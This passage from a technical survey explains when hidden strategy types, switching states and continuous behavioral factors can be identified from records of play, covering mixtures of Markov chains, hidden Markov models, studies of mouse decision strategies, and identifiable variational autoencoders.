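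Trajectories must also be long compared with the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting point stops mattering. Ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the particular types, the algorithm needs K²S trajectories, where S is the number of states, each K^(3/2) times the mixing time in length, to label every trajectory correctly with high probability. The constants can be very large because the required length grows as 1/Δ⁶ and the required number of trajectories as 1/Δ⁸, where Δ is the difference between types. Halving Δ multiplies the length by 64 and the number of trajectories by 256. Kausik and colleagues consider these bounds conservative.

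The method was tested on 1,000 trajectories from two versions of an 8 × 8 gridworld, one of which tended to push the agent toward the worst neighboring square. It averaged 96.6 percent accuracy, against 73.2 percent for EM from random starting points. Its clustering step improved sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long, almost three times the mixing time of about 25. Both methods had the same trajectories, so the gap in accuracy comes from how well each searched for a solution, not from what can be learned from the data. The agent used the same policy in both worlds, so the experiment separated two environments. It is evidence about separating strategies only insofar as an opponent can be treated as an environment.

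Labeling individuals requires longer records than recovering the population. In population 1, an analyst who knows both rates and shares exactly and assigns each player to the likelier type still mislabels 10.4 percent of players after three moves and 1.2 percent after 11. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) accordingly sets a tolerated share of wrong labels, which may depend on the number and length of the trajectories.

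### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists use similar mixtures to study repeated decisions, such as whether to work or stay in school. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) gives conditions for recovering the types without assuming a particular formula for their behavior. In the simplest case, people respond to an observed circumstance, such as a wage, that changes in the same way for all types. Three periods are then enough if the circumstance takes at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to it differently enough. Each sequence of circumstances adds equations, so the number of equations grows much faster than the number of unknowns.

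If past choices affect current ones, this approach requires six periods. The analyst selects records in which periods 1, 3 and 5 had the same outcome, for example mutual cooperation. If only the last outcome affects the current choice, periods 2, 4 and 6 in these records again provide three observations that are independent given the type.

Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in this argument. The analyst must repeat it for every possible previous outcome, and each repetition recovers the types in an arbitrary order. Suppose that after mutual cooperation, one type cooperates with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. When only the partner defected, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. The argument does not determine whether the type with 0.9 is also the type with 0.7. With two types and four possible outcomes, the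 analyst could match the types across outcomes in eight ways, each giving a different pair of strategies. Hu and Shum had earlier solved this by assuming a known ordering, such as that one type always has the higher average outcome, but this can be hard to justify.

Higgins and Jochmans closed the gap by using records that pass through two outcomes in succession, which tie a type's behavior after one to its behavior after the other. Four periods are enough to separate the types if three conditions hold. The types' distributions over the next outcome must be linearly independent after every outcome. The types must also differ in how likely they are to return to each outcome by some path. Finally, at least one outcome must connect to every other by a path that all types take with positive probability.

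The first condition is a problem for the prisoner's dilemma, because Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat both cooperate after mutual cooperation. Longer records relax this condition, since the analyst can compare sequences of several rounds, including a partner's defection and the response to it. With four possible outcomes per round, the theorem also allows more types as records get longer, up to four with four rounds and up to 16 with six.

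If the partner also has a hidden type, the analyst can treat each pair as one unit. Four types of player make 16 ordered pairings, so this theorem requires at least six rounds. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) similarly assigns one fixed hidden type to each market of competing firms.

### One choice per person

*Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) requires at least six periods when the previous choice affects the current one, and it assumes that any observation could have come from any type. Sometimes an analyst can rule out some types for an observation. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study what an analyst can learn from a single set of aggregate choices when they know only which options each type might choose, for example that vegans never choose animal products.

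Let p be the observed share of each option, M the matrix of each type's choice probabilities, and π the vector of type shares, so that p = Mπ. A matching assigns each type a different option that it might choose. By the central theorem, the type shares are generically identifiable if a matching exists, identifiable for all parameter values if there is exactly one, and never identifiable if there is none.

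Suppose that each "option" is a complete record of play against the scripted partner who defects in round 4. Without errors, Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger each produce a different record, so there is exactly one matching, and one game per player is enough to recover the shares. Against a partner who always cooperates, Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger produce the same record, so no matching exists and their separate shares cannot be recovered, however many players are observed.

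However, recovering the shares with this theorem requires knowing the choice probabilities in M. Suppose one type always cooperates, another can defect, and 30 percent of players defect. There is only one matching, but the second type could make up 30 percent of the population and always defect, or 60 percent and defect half the time. An analyst who knows only which choices are possible can determine whether the shares could be calculated from the choice probabilities, but still needs those probabilities to calculate them.

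Kops and colleagues combine matchings with Kruskal's theorem to recover both. Their condition requires three choices per person, independent given the type, and enough variety in what the types might choose on each occasion. In the example, even two choices would be enough, because only the second type ever defects, so the share of defectors who defect again gives that type's defection rate. Choices that a type never makes can also show which recovered type is which, since only one of them never defects.

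### The wrong number or kind of types

Most of these results assume that the analyst knows the number of types. Three moves identified population 1 only among populations with two types. In a third population, 18 percent always cooperate, 18 percent always defect, and 64 percent toss a coin each round. The probability of cooperating on every move is 0.5 for one move, 0.18 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.34 for two, and 0.18 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.26 for three, as in population 1. Only a fourth move separates them, with P(CCCC) equal to 0.2056 in population 1 and 0.22 in the third population.

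The three moves do establish that there is more than one type. In general, only such a lower bound on the number of types is identifiable, as Bunting (2024) notes in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*. Stronger assumptions can determine the number itself. Under the conditions of Higgins and Jochmans, it equals the rank of a matrix that the analyst can estimate. In Bunting's model, the data determine any finite number of types, or a continuous range. The analyst must assume a formula for payoffs, a distribution for random influences on choice, and an observed circumstance that varies continuously and affects payoffs. Bunting also notes that Kasahara and Shimotsu acknowledge that their requirement of sufficiently different responses cannot be tested with the observed data.

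Researchers often choose the number of types by fitting models with different numbers of types and comparing their likelihoods, with or without a penalty for complexity. Citing work by Fitzpatrick and Stewart, Kausik and colleagues warn that for mixtures of Markov chains this method can give the wrong number even with infinite data. They suggest instead counting the large eigenvalues from the first step of their algorithm, but this is also a heuristic.

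Nearly identical types are identifiable in theory but can be impossible to separate in practice. If the rates in population 1 were 0.55 and 0.45, the variance of cooperation rates would fall from 0.09 to 0.0025. With two moves per player, it takes about 30 players for the original variance to exceed twice its standard error, but about 40,000 for the smaller one. These samples are only large enough to detect that the players differ, and recovering the two rates takes more players.

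A separate problem arises when the candidate list omits a strategy that some players use. Methods that estimate each type's behavior freely need no list, but they still limit how many past moves a player's choice can depend on. A memory-1 model, for example, cannot represent the verbal version of Grim Trigger. Extra observations can expose such errors. If an analyst fits two types to the first three moves and predicts P(CCCC) = 0.2056, an observed value of 0.22 shows that the model is wrong. The mismatch does not identify the missing strategy, but an experimenter can ask participants to write down the rules they use.

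Ignoring differences in how consistently agents choose can also create false types. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) models agents who choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the agent and a higher "temperature" λ makes choices more random. If cooperating is worth one unit more than defecting to two agents, the one with λ = 0.72 cooperates 80 percent of the time and the one with λ = 2.47 only 60 percent. Fitting a single temperature to both would make the second agent appear to value cooperation less.

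Zhu and colleagues' model combines several sets of preferences with several temperatures. Given a known environment, normalized preferences and long enough trajectories, they derive conditions under which the data determine the number of each, their values and their shares, up to relabeling. Under the same conditions, a model with one temperature and the same total number of types cannot reproduce the data, so differences in temperature are detectable in principle. They applied the method to 140 migration records from 79 white storks. A model with four sets of preferences and three temperatures scored better than the single-temperature models on a criterion that penalizes complexity. This is evidence that the storks differ in how consistently they follow their preferences, but nobody knows the birds' actual preferences, so the four groups remain unconfirmed.

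## When can changes of strategy within one agent be recovered?

A player might cooperate for thirty rounds, defect for ten and then go back to cooperating. A mixture of fixed types cannot represent this player, because it assigns each player one strategy for the whole record. A hidden Markov model (HMM) allows the strategy to change. In every round the player is in one of r hidden states, and the state sets the probability of each action. Between rounds the state changes according to a transition matrix A, where Aⱼₖ is the probability of moving from state j to state k.

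### Three moves in a row

Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.9 in a friendly state and 0.1 in a hostile one, and stays in the current state with probability 0.9 each round. In the long run, the player spends half the time in each state.

An analyst who sees only pairs of consecutive moves can't recover this model. A player who follows it cooperates twice in 37.8 percent of pairs, but so does a player who always cooperates in one state, always defects in the other, and stays in the same state from one round to the next with probability 0.756. Sequences of three consecutive moves distinguish the two, because the player in this model cooperates in both the first and third rounds 35.2 percent of the time, and the other player does so 31.6 percent of the time.

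The third move helps because it separates how much the states differ from how long they last. With two states, the covariance between moves k rounds apart is Vλᵏ, where V is the variance of the cooperation rate across states and λ = A₁₁ + A₂₂ − 1 measures persistence. For the first player, the covariance is 0.128 at one round and 0.1024 at two. Their ratio gives λ = 0.8, and dividing 0.128 by 0.8 gives V = 0.16, so the two rates lie 0.4 above and below the average of 0.5. (If the states were not equally common, the analyst would also need the probability of three cooperative moves in a row.)

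Allman and colleagues proved a general result by turning the HMM into a problem about fixed types. They pick a round in the middle of a short window and treat its hidden state as the type. Earlier moves can affect later ones only through the hidden states, so once we know the state in the middle round, the past moves, the present move and the future moves are independent of each other. Their joint probabilities form a three-way table, or tensor, to which Kruskal's condition applies. If κ actions are possible, the model is generically identifiable up to relabeling from 2k + 1 consecutive moves, provided that

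(k + κ − 1 choose κ − 1) ≥ r.

With two possible actions, 2r − 1 consecutive moves are enough for r states, so three moves are enough for two states and five are enough for three states. With four possible actions, three moves are enough for up to four states and five for up to ten. One long record of a single agent contains many such windows, so the analyst doesn't need data from a population.

The theorem assumes that the number of states is known, and it has exceptions. If the rows of A are identical, the player draws a new state every round regardless of the old one. Every move is then independent with the same probability of cooperation, and the analyst can recover only the average cooperation rate from the record. If the player can never get from some states to others, one record shows only part of the model, and the analyst faces the same problem as with fixed types.

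As with fixed types, an analyst who knows every parameter may still be unsure which state the player was in during a given round. Suppose the first player defects in one round and is in the friendly state in the rounds just before and after. Staying friendly and defecting anyway has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and becoming hostile for one round has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The probability that the player was friendly when defecting is therefore 90 percent, and further play does not change that figure.

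### One rule or a switch between two

The theorem assumes that each move depends only on the current state. Without that assumption, a single rule can produce the same behavior as switching between two. For example, Ann starts with Always Cooperate or Always Defect, chosen by coin toss, and switches to the other with probability 0.1 after each round. Ben tosses a coin in the first round and after that repeats his own last move with probability 0.9. Whatever their partners do, a record with m repetitions and n changes has probability 0.5 × 0.9ᵐ × 0.1ⁿ for both players, so we cannot tell from the records which of them is switching between two strategies.

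An experimenter could separate them by having the software turn a cooperative move into a defection and show the player the altered result. Ann is probably still using Always Cooperate, so she cooperates in the next round with probability 0.9. Ben follows the recorded move, which is now a defection, so he cooperates with probability 0.1. The test fails if Ben instead follows the move he intended, because his intention is then a hidden state and nothing distinguishes him from Ann.

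When the hidden states randomize, the imitator needs a longer memory. An imitator of the friendly and hostile player in the earlier example would cooperate with probability 0.5 in the first round, 0.756 after one cooperative move of their own, and 0.805 after two. In general, the imitator needs the whole record, as did the single player who imitated four types.

### Rules that respond to the past

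A player who switches between Tit for Tat and Always Defect has both a hidden state and a memory. *Asymptotic properties of the maximum likelihood estimator in autoregressive models* defines a class of models in which each observation depends on a hidden "regime" and on a fixed number of earlier observations. An HMM is the special case with no memory. In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) explain that the tensor argument fails for models with memory because consecutive observations influence each other directly, so the past and the future remain linked even when the analyst knows the regime.

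Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023) describe another way to recover changes of strategy in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*. With K regimes and T steps there are Kᵀ possible sequences of regimes, and the model is a mixture of the distributions that these sequences produce. The mixture is identifiable if none of those distributions is a weighted sum of others. They guarantee this for continuous observations, such as offers of money, that are normally distributed with a mean depending on the regime and the previous observation.

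The theorem depends heavily on the noise being normal, because a mixture of two different normal distributions is never normal. If a bargainer repeats the last offer in one regime and halves it in the other, the offers that follow an offer of 0.4 cluster around 0.4 and 0.2, and no single rule with normal noise produces two clusters. But a single rule whose noise had two peaks would produce them, and fitting the model would wrongly give two regimes. The theorem does not apply to Ann and Ben because cooperation and defection are not continuous. Ben can imitate Ann because choosing at random between two biased coins is equivalent to flipping a single biased coin.

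The regimes must also differ in their means or variances, and these must be analytic functions of the last observation. The values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere, so two regimes cannot follow the same rule over one range of offers and different rules outside it. This excludes threshold rules such as "match the last offer unless it is below 0.3". The theorem places no conditions on how the agent switches between regimes, so a regime can be brief. It recovers the number of regimes and their rules up to relabeling, and also the transition matrix if the regimes follow a stationary Markov chain.

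A switching dynamical system adds a layer of hidden continuous variables, such as caution and forgiveness. The regime governs these variables, and a decoder turns them into observations. If the decoder is piecewise linear and roughly one-to-one, and the distribution of the observation noise is known, the 2023 theorem shows that the hidden variables can be recovered up to an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch and mix them. The analyst would learn when the player's regime changed but could not tell forgiveness from a blend of forgiveness and caution.

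Two papers from 2026 relax different parts of this setup. The paper on multi-lag dependence lets rules respond to several past observations. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the probability of switching depend on the hidden variables, so a player can become hostile because trust has fallen. It also allows any invertible decoder, but needs stronger conditions on the regimes.

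| Result | Noise | Separation of regimes | Persistence | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching dynamical systems (2023) | Normal in the dynamics; known distribution for observations | Means or variances differ and are analytic | No condition | Regimes up to relabeling; hidden variables up to an affine transformation |
| Multi-lag dependence (January 2026) | Normal in the dynamics, with further restrictions on the hidden variables' noise | The same, as functions of several past observations | No condition | Regimes up to relabeling; hidden variables up to order and scale |
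| Recurrent switching (May 2026) | Normal, and independent across hidden variables within a regime | Analytic means, distinct regimes, and histories that clearly favor each regime | Somewhere in the hidden space, every regime is more likely to continue than to end | Regimes and switching rule up to relabeling; hidden variables up to an affine transformation, or up to order and scale if variances change in different proportions across regimes |

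The condition about histories is the hardest to judge in practice. For each regime, some history must make that regime more likely than all the others together, and these histories must end at the same point. In an example with three regimes, a single step to one endpoint is at least 148 times as likely under the right regime as under either alternative. For another endpoint, the factor is only 1.95. The general bound requires a factor of 2 even when regimes rarely switch, so the analyst would need a longer history. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not extend easily to arbitrary nonlinear dynamics.

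They tested their method on videos of a ball bouncing in a box, where the regime is the ball's direction of motion, which changes when it hits a wall. On a scale where 1 means perfect labeling, their model scored 1.000 on the frames it observed and 0.932 on its predictions for the next 36 frames. A version whose switches ignored the ball's position scored 0.867 and 0.362. A competing model with position-dependent switches but no identifiability guarantee scored 0.998 and 0.913, so most of the improvement came from letting position affect the switches. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) extends the theory to other noise families and to variables that affect each other within the same time step.

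### Do mice switch strategies?

Trained mice and rats often make mistakes on easy trials. The classic explanation is that the animal ignores the stimulus on a random 10 to 20 percent of trials, called lapses. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) asked whether the lapses come in runs. They analyzed data from 37 mice that saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to report the side for a water reward.

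Their model is an HMM in which the state determines how the mouse weighs the available information. In state k, the probability of choosing right is

1 / (1 + exp(−x·wₖ)),

where x contains the stimulus, a constant that captures side bias, the previous choice and the previous stimulus side, and wₖ contains the weights. The classic account is a version with two states and identical rows in A, since each trial has the same chance of a lapse. A plot of choices against stimulus strength cannot settle the matter, because a model with three long-lasting states can produce the same curve. The order of the trials carries the evidence.

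For most mice, the fitted three-state model had an engaged state, in which choices depended mainly on the stimulus, and two biased states, one biased to the left and one to the right. The median mouse was engaged on 69 percent of trials. The median expected stay was 24 trials in the engaged state and 12 or 13 in the biased states, whereas lapses at a rate of 20 percent would last 1.25 trials on average. For one mouse, 900 held-out trials were about 10²⁴ times as probable under the three-state model as under the lapse model.

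This is strong evidence that lapses cluster, but weaker evidence that there are exactly three strategies. Models with four and five states made slightly better predictions, but Ashwood and colleagues kept three states because they were easier to interpret. Adding a fourth state mostly split the engaged state into two with slightly different biases. The identifiability theorems above do not cover this model, because the HMM theorem excludes choices that depend on previous choices and the Gaussian theorems exclude binary choices.

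A mouse's attention might also drift gradually, and an HMM would then cut the drift into artificial states. To check, Ashwood and colleagues fitted a rival model, PsyTrack, in which the weights follow a random walk. The three-state HMM predicted held-out choices better than PsyTrack for all 37 mice. The team also fitted both models to simulated mice. The HMM did better when the simulated mice switched between states, but the two models did about equally well when the weights drifted. The HMM's clear advantage on the real mice is therefore hard to explain by drift of the simulated kind.

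The comparison with PsyTrack does not test another possible explanation, long memory. The model's inputs reach back only one trial, so if a run of unrewarded choices affected a mouse for the next twenty trials, the effect could look like a hidden state. Beron, Neufeld and colleagues found in *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making* (2022) that thirsty mice used their recent actions and outcomes to choose between two options. Researchers could test for long memory by adding longer histories to the inputs and checking whether the states still last as long.

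*Diurnal rhythms of choice* compared Ashwood's kind of model, fitted to rats, with one in which the animal accumulates evidence up to a threshold. The two models' states overlapped more than chance would predict in every rat, and the models predicted choices about equally well. So the states do not depend much on how one models a single decision. But this agreement can't show that the states are discrete, because both models assume they are.

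Measurements that were not used to fit the model are better evidence. Response times differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 of Ashwood's mice, and the most extreme times came from the biased states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links similar performance states to arousal and spontaneous movement in mice on a running wheel. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* cites work in which mice relied on different neural circuits in different states. These findings suggest that the states reflect something in the animal, though arousal could itself vary gradually.

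### Recovering behavior without the mechanism

In Ashwood's model, the mouse's choices do not affect its next internal state. Nicoletti and Celani (2026) drop this restriction in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*. Their "finite state controller" picks an action according to its internal state, then updates that state using the action and what the agent observes next. They infer the whole controller from sequences of actions and observations, without modeling the environment.

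They first tried the method on artificial agents whose rules they knew. One agent adds up the digits it receives and chooses action A if the total is even and B if it is odd. From 50 records of 100 steps each, the method found a controller that reproduces the agent's behavior exactly, for records of any length. The controller has a starting state, a state for A and a state for B, and it switches between the last two whenever an odd digit arrives, whereas the agent keeps a running total. Someone who took these three states for the agent's mechanism would therefore be wrong, even though the controller predicts every action correctly.

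Another agent, which searches for a chemical by comparing its last two detections, has several equivalent controllers that differ by more than a relabeling of states. Nicoletti and Celani consider each an equally valid description of the strategy, which is reasonable if a strategy is a rule for choosing actions. With enough states, an exact fit is easy. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has about a million possible histories over ten steps, and a controller with one state for each history could copy any behavior over those steps. The method is informative because it looks for controllers with few states.

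Its application to rats shows how little behavior may say about whether the internal states are discrete. The rats heard clicks on both sides and then went to the side with more. In the simplest controller that fits well, the rat is in a "left" or a "right" state. A click on the opposite side makes it switch with probability ε ≈ 0.2, and at the end it goes where its state points. Nicoletti and Celani show that the chance of going right, minus the chance of going left, follows

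φ(t + 1) = (1 − ε)φ(t) + εy,

where y is 1 for a right click and −1 for a left click. A rat with no discrete states could keep φ as a running score and go right with probability (1 + φ)/2. With one choice per trial, the two rats behave identically for every sequence of clicks. An unexpected second choice without new clicks could separate them, because the first rat would repeat itself if its state persisted, while the second would choose afresh unless it was influenced by its first choice.

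In one task, mice had to notice which of two ports was currently giving rewards more often. HMMs like Ashwood's failed to reproduce how the mice committed to a port, even when the models let choices depend on earlier actions, but a four-state controller reproduced it closely. This suggests that the mice's own actions affected their internal states. The override that separates Ann from Ben would test this directly by giving a mouse the result of a choice it did not make.

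Brain recordings from rats in another choice task show that a model can predict behavior well and still leave out part of the mechanism. *Parallel Representation of Value-Based and Finite State-Based Strategies* found that an eight-state strategy predicted the rats' choices better than the best model in which rats learn the value of each action. Yet neurons in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, encoded variables from both models.

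## How do auxiliary variables identify continuous strategy factors?

Players can differ by degree as well as by type or state. Suppose two continuous factors, risk tolerance and cooperativeness, determine how much money players gamble and how much they give to a partner. If the factors are independent standard normal variables, a researcher can't distinguish them from rotated versions of themselves with a single set of data, but can do so by adding a second set collected under different conditions.

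Suppose the players next face an unfamiliar gamble, and their reactions differ so much that the variance of risk tolerance rises from 1 to 4, while cooperativeness does not change. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference (cooperativeness minus risk tolerance), each divided by √2. The new factors are independent in the first condition but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. A model that requires independent factors in both conditions therefore excludes this rotation and every other one except quarter and half turns, which only swap the factors or flip their signs.

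The gamble each player faces is an auxiliary variable, an additional observed quantity u that shifts the distribution of the latent strategy factors. The factors must therefore be dispositions that the gamble can change. If they were fixed traits and the experimenter assigned players to gambles at random, the traits would have the same distribution in every group, and u would not help identify them.

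### From time segments to any observed variable

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that this kind of variation can identify factors even when the decoder is nonlinear. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a record into segments and trains a neural network to predict which segment each observation came from. The method uses the network's last hidden layer, not its predictions, because that layer has to represent whatever differs between segments.

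In the simplest version, the log density of factor i in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ) plus a constant. The function q stays the same throughout. For a normal distribution with a changing variance, for example, it is −z²/2. A perfect classifier has to work out how much more probable an observation is in segment τ than in segment 1:

log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(zᵢ) + constant.

The decoder cancels from this equation because it is the same in both segments. If the differences in λ have rank n, where n is the number of factors, the hidden layer equals the values q(zᵢ) up to an invertible linear transformation. Reaching rank n requires at least n + 1 segments.

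Hyvärinen and Morioka then use linear ICA to undo the linear transformation. Khemakhem and colleagues object that this last step relies on a very large number of segments whose distributions vary at random, which is unrealistic when there are only a few. Squaring a factor also hides its sign, so a very cautious player and a very reckless one would look alike. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign is recoverable in principle but concede that the procedure in their proof may be very hard to carry out.

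The classifier can also classify segments accurately without separating the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues simulated data in which the mean of one measurement differed so much between segments that this measurement alone was enough to identify the segment. The classifier was accurate, but its hidden layer did not recover the factors. Another method recovered them from the same data, so the data did not cause the failure.

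*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) replaced the time segment with any observed variable u, as long as the factors are independent given u. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs with u shuffled. For n factors, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 values of u, which must change the slopes and curvatures of the factors' log densities in 2n linearly independent ways. The network then recovers the factors separately, up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one.

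If u controls only one parameter per factor in an exponential family, this requirement cannot hold, and the paper proves only that the factors can be recovered up to a linear mixture. Normal distributions with changing means and variances do satisfy the paper's condition, although it mistakenly says in passing that they are too simple for the theorem.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

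Khemakhem and colleagues built the same idea into a variational autoencoder. Their identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) assumes that

x = f(z) + ε,

where z contains n factors, the decoder f turns them into at least n measurements of behavior, and ε is noise that does not depend on z or u. Given u, the factors are independent, and each has a distribution from an exponential family, a class that includes the normal, gamma and many other common distributions:

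p(z|u) = Πᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

Each factor has k functions Tᵢⱼ, known as sufficient statistics, and u sets their weights λᵢⱼ(u). Qᵢ is a baseline that u does not affect, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to one. A normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on u has k = 2, with T = (z, z²) and λ = (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)).

The main theorem has four conditions:

1. The noise has a known distribution whose Fourier transform is nonzero almost everywhere. Normal noise qualifies.
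2. The decoder is injective, meaning that different factor values never give the same noise-free behavior.
3. The sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and those of each factor are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
4. There are nk + 1 values of u, labeled u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the matrix L = (λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀)) is invertible.

The fourth condition is this theorem's version of sufficient variability, the requirement that u shift the latent variables in enough independent ways. Under these conditions, if a fitted model (marked with tildes) gives the same distribution of x as the true model for every u, then

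T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where z and z̃ are the true and fitted factors behind the same noise-free behavior, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector.

The proof begins by removing the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a distribution by that of the noise, so Khemakhem and colleagues can divide it out and conclude that the noise-free distributions also match. They then take logarithms and subtract the equation for u₀ from the equations for the other nk values of u. Every term that depends only on x cancels, including the decoder's local stretching of space. This leaves the linear equations

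Lᵀ T(z) = L̃ᵀ T̃(z̃) + b,

and multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives the result. The third condition ensures that A is invertible.

At this point A could still mix the factors. A second theorem rules this out if k is at least 2, the sufficient statistics are twice differentiable and the decoder has all its second-order cross derivatives. Differentiating the equation with respect to two different true factors makes the left side zero, because each statistic depends on only one factor. The right side must then also be zero, which is possible only if no fitted factor depends on more than one true factor. A third theorem rules out mixing for k = 1 if the statistic is not monotonic (for example, z² rather than z) and the decoder's partial derivatives are continuous.

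For normal factors the result is even tighter, and the analyst recovers each factor up to its scale and zero point. This is because both z and z² must be quadratic functions of z̃, which is possible only if z is a linear function of z̃ plus a constant.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with five factors and 40 time segments of 1,000 observations each. The average correlation between true and recovered factors was above 0.95, while three variational autoencoders that ignored the segments failed to recover the factors. The factors' variances changed from segment to segment, so six suitable segments would have satisfied the theorem. The simulation therefore shows that the method can work with many more segments than the theorem requires, but it is weaker evidence about how the method performs with the minimum.

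### Two factors and five tasks

With two normal factors whose means and variances both vary, n = 2 and k = 2, so the theorem requires 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 suitable tasks. Here is a hypothetical set that works. The last column shows how λ = (μ₁/σ₁², −1/(2σ₁²), μ₂/σ₂², −1/(2σ₂²)) differs from its value in the baseline task.

| Task | Risk tolerance (mean, variance) | Cooperativeness (mean, variance) | Change in λ |
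|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | none |
| Small stakes | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Unfamiliar gamble | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | (0, 0.375, 0, 0) |
| Partner from the same team | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Anonymous partner | 0, 1 | 0, 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0.375) |

The four changes form an invertible matrix. Real tasks could each change all four numbers, and the matrix would still be invertible as long as the changes were linearly independent. Five tasks are not enough if their changes are linearly dependent. For example, if the tasks were five levels of stakes that always raised both means by the same amount, every change would be a multiple of (1, 0, 1, 0), and levels beyond the second would add no independent changes.

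The opening example needed only two conditions because it considered only rotations. The theorem also has to exclude every nonlinear redefinition of the factors. Its requirements are sufficient but may not always be necessary, so an analyst with four tasks might still be able to identify the factors, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

If the analyst knows that the means stay at zero and only the variances change, then k = 1 and three tasks are enough. Khemakhem and colleagues give an example in which one variance equals u and the other equals u², so any three different positive values of u satisfy the fourth condition.

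If only the factor means change between tasks, no number of tasks is enough to identify the factors. Suppose both variances are always 1. The analyst can rotate the factors and their means by 45 degrees, and the new factors are still independent with variance 1. In the table, small stakes raise risk tolerance by 1 and do not change cooperativeness. In the rotated model, small stakes raise one factor by 0.71 and lower the other by 0.71, and the predicted behavior is identical. Rotations preserve distances, so the analyst can still measure how much two tasks differ in their effects on players, but cannot tell whether the difference is in risk tolerance, cooperativeness or a blend of the two.

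### Choosing an auxiliary variable for an agent

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner suggest time, the past of a series, class labels and experimental conditions as auxiliary variables. Data on strategic agents include several candidates, but each can affect behavior other than through the factors.

| Auxiliary variable | How it could shift the factors | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Payoffs or wording change how cautious or generous the agent is | Different tasks offer different actions |
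| Opponent | The agent cooperates more with some partners than with others | The opponent's moves also change the agent's moves directly |
| Time | Dispositions drift over a session | The agent also learns how the game works |
| Instructions | An evaluator asks the agent to be more careful or more generous | "Offer at least 0.3" fixes the action, whatever the agent's dispositions |
| Training checkpoint | Training makes an AI system more or less cooperative | Training also changes how dispositions turn into actions |

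The problems in the last column violate an exclusion restriction, the assumption that u affects behavior only through the factors. In the iVAE, this means that the decoder and the noise must be the same for every value of u. Suppose a task doubles the amount of money that players divide, and everyone offers the same share as before. Offers in dollars are now twice as spread out. An analyst who assumes a fixed decoder would conclude that the players' generosity has become more variable. (Recording offers as shares would avoid this particular mistake.)

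A changing decoder can also make the wrong factors look identified. Suppose risk tolerance and cooperativeness are independent standard normal variables in two tasks, but the second task doubles the effect of their sum on behavior. The only independent factors that fit both tasks with a fixed linear decoder are the sum and the difference, so an analyst who assumes the decoder is fixed would reject risk tolerance and cooperativeness as the factors and have no evidence of the mistake.

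Instructions are probably the most promising auxiliary variable, because an evaluator can write many, assign them at random and keep the task the same. They should address dispositions and leave the choice of action open. If the auxiliary variable is the opponent, the evaluator can script the opponent's moves and change only what the agent is told about the opponent's identity. Checkpoints are the weakest candidate, since training adjusts the whole system at once and nothing keeps the decoder fixed. They may also lie close to a single path, in which case even a hundred would provide few independent changes. The identity of a demonstrator is another possible auxiliary variable, discussed in the next section.

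The auxiliary variable has to bring in information that x does not already contain. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner explain why it can't be computed from the behavior itself, for example by grouping players by their offers. Suppose an offer equals risk tolerance plus cooperativeness. Among players who made the same offer, those with more of one factor must have less of the other, so the factors are dependent within each group even if they are independent overall.

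### Dependent factors and discrete actions

The factors themselves may also be dependent. Suppose risk tolerance and cooperativeness have variance 1 in two tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. Their sum and difference are independent in both tasks, so the iVAE would return those as the factors and fit perfectly. A linear decoder with independent factors can explain any two covariance matrices, but generally not three. Additional tasks can therefore expose the error, at least when the decoder is close to linear.

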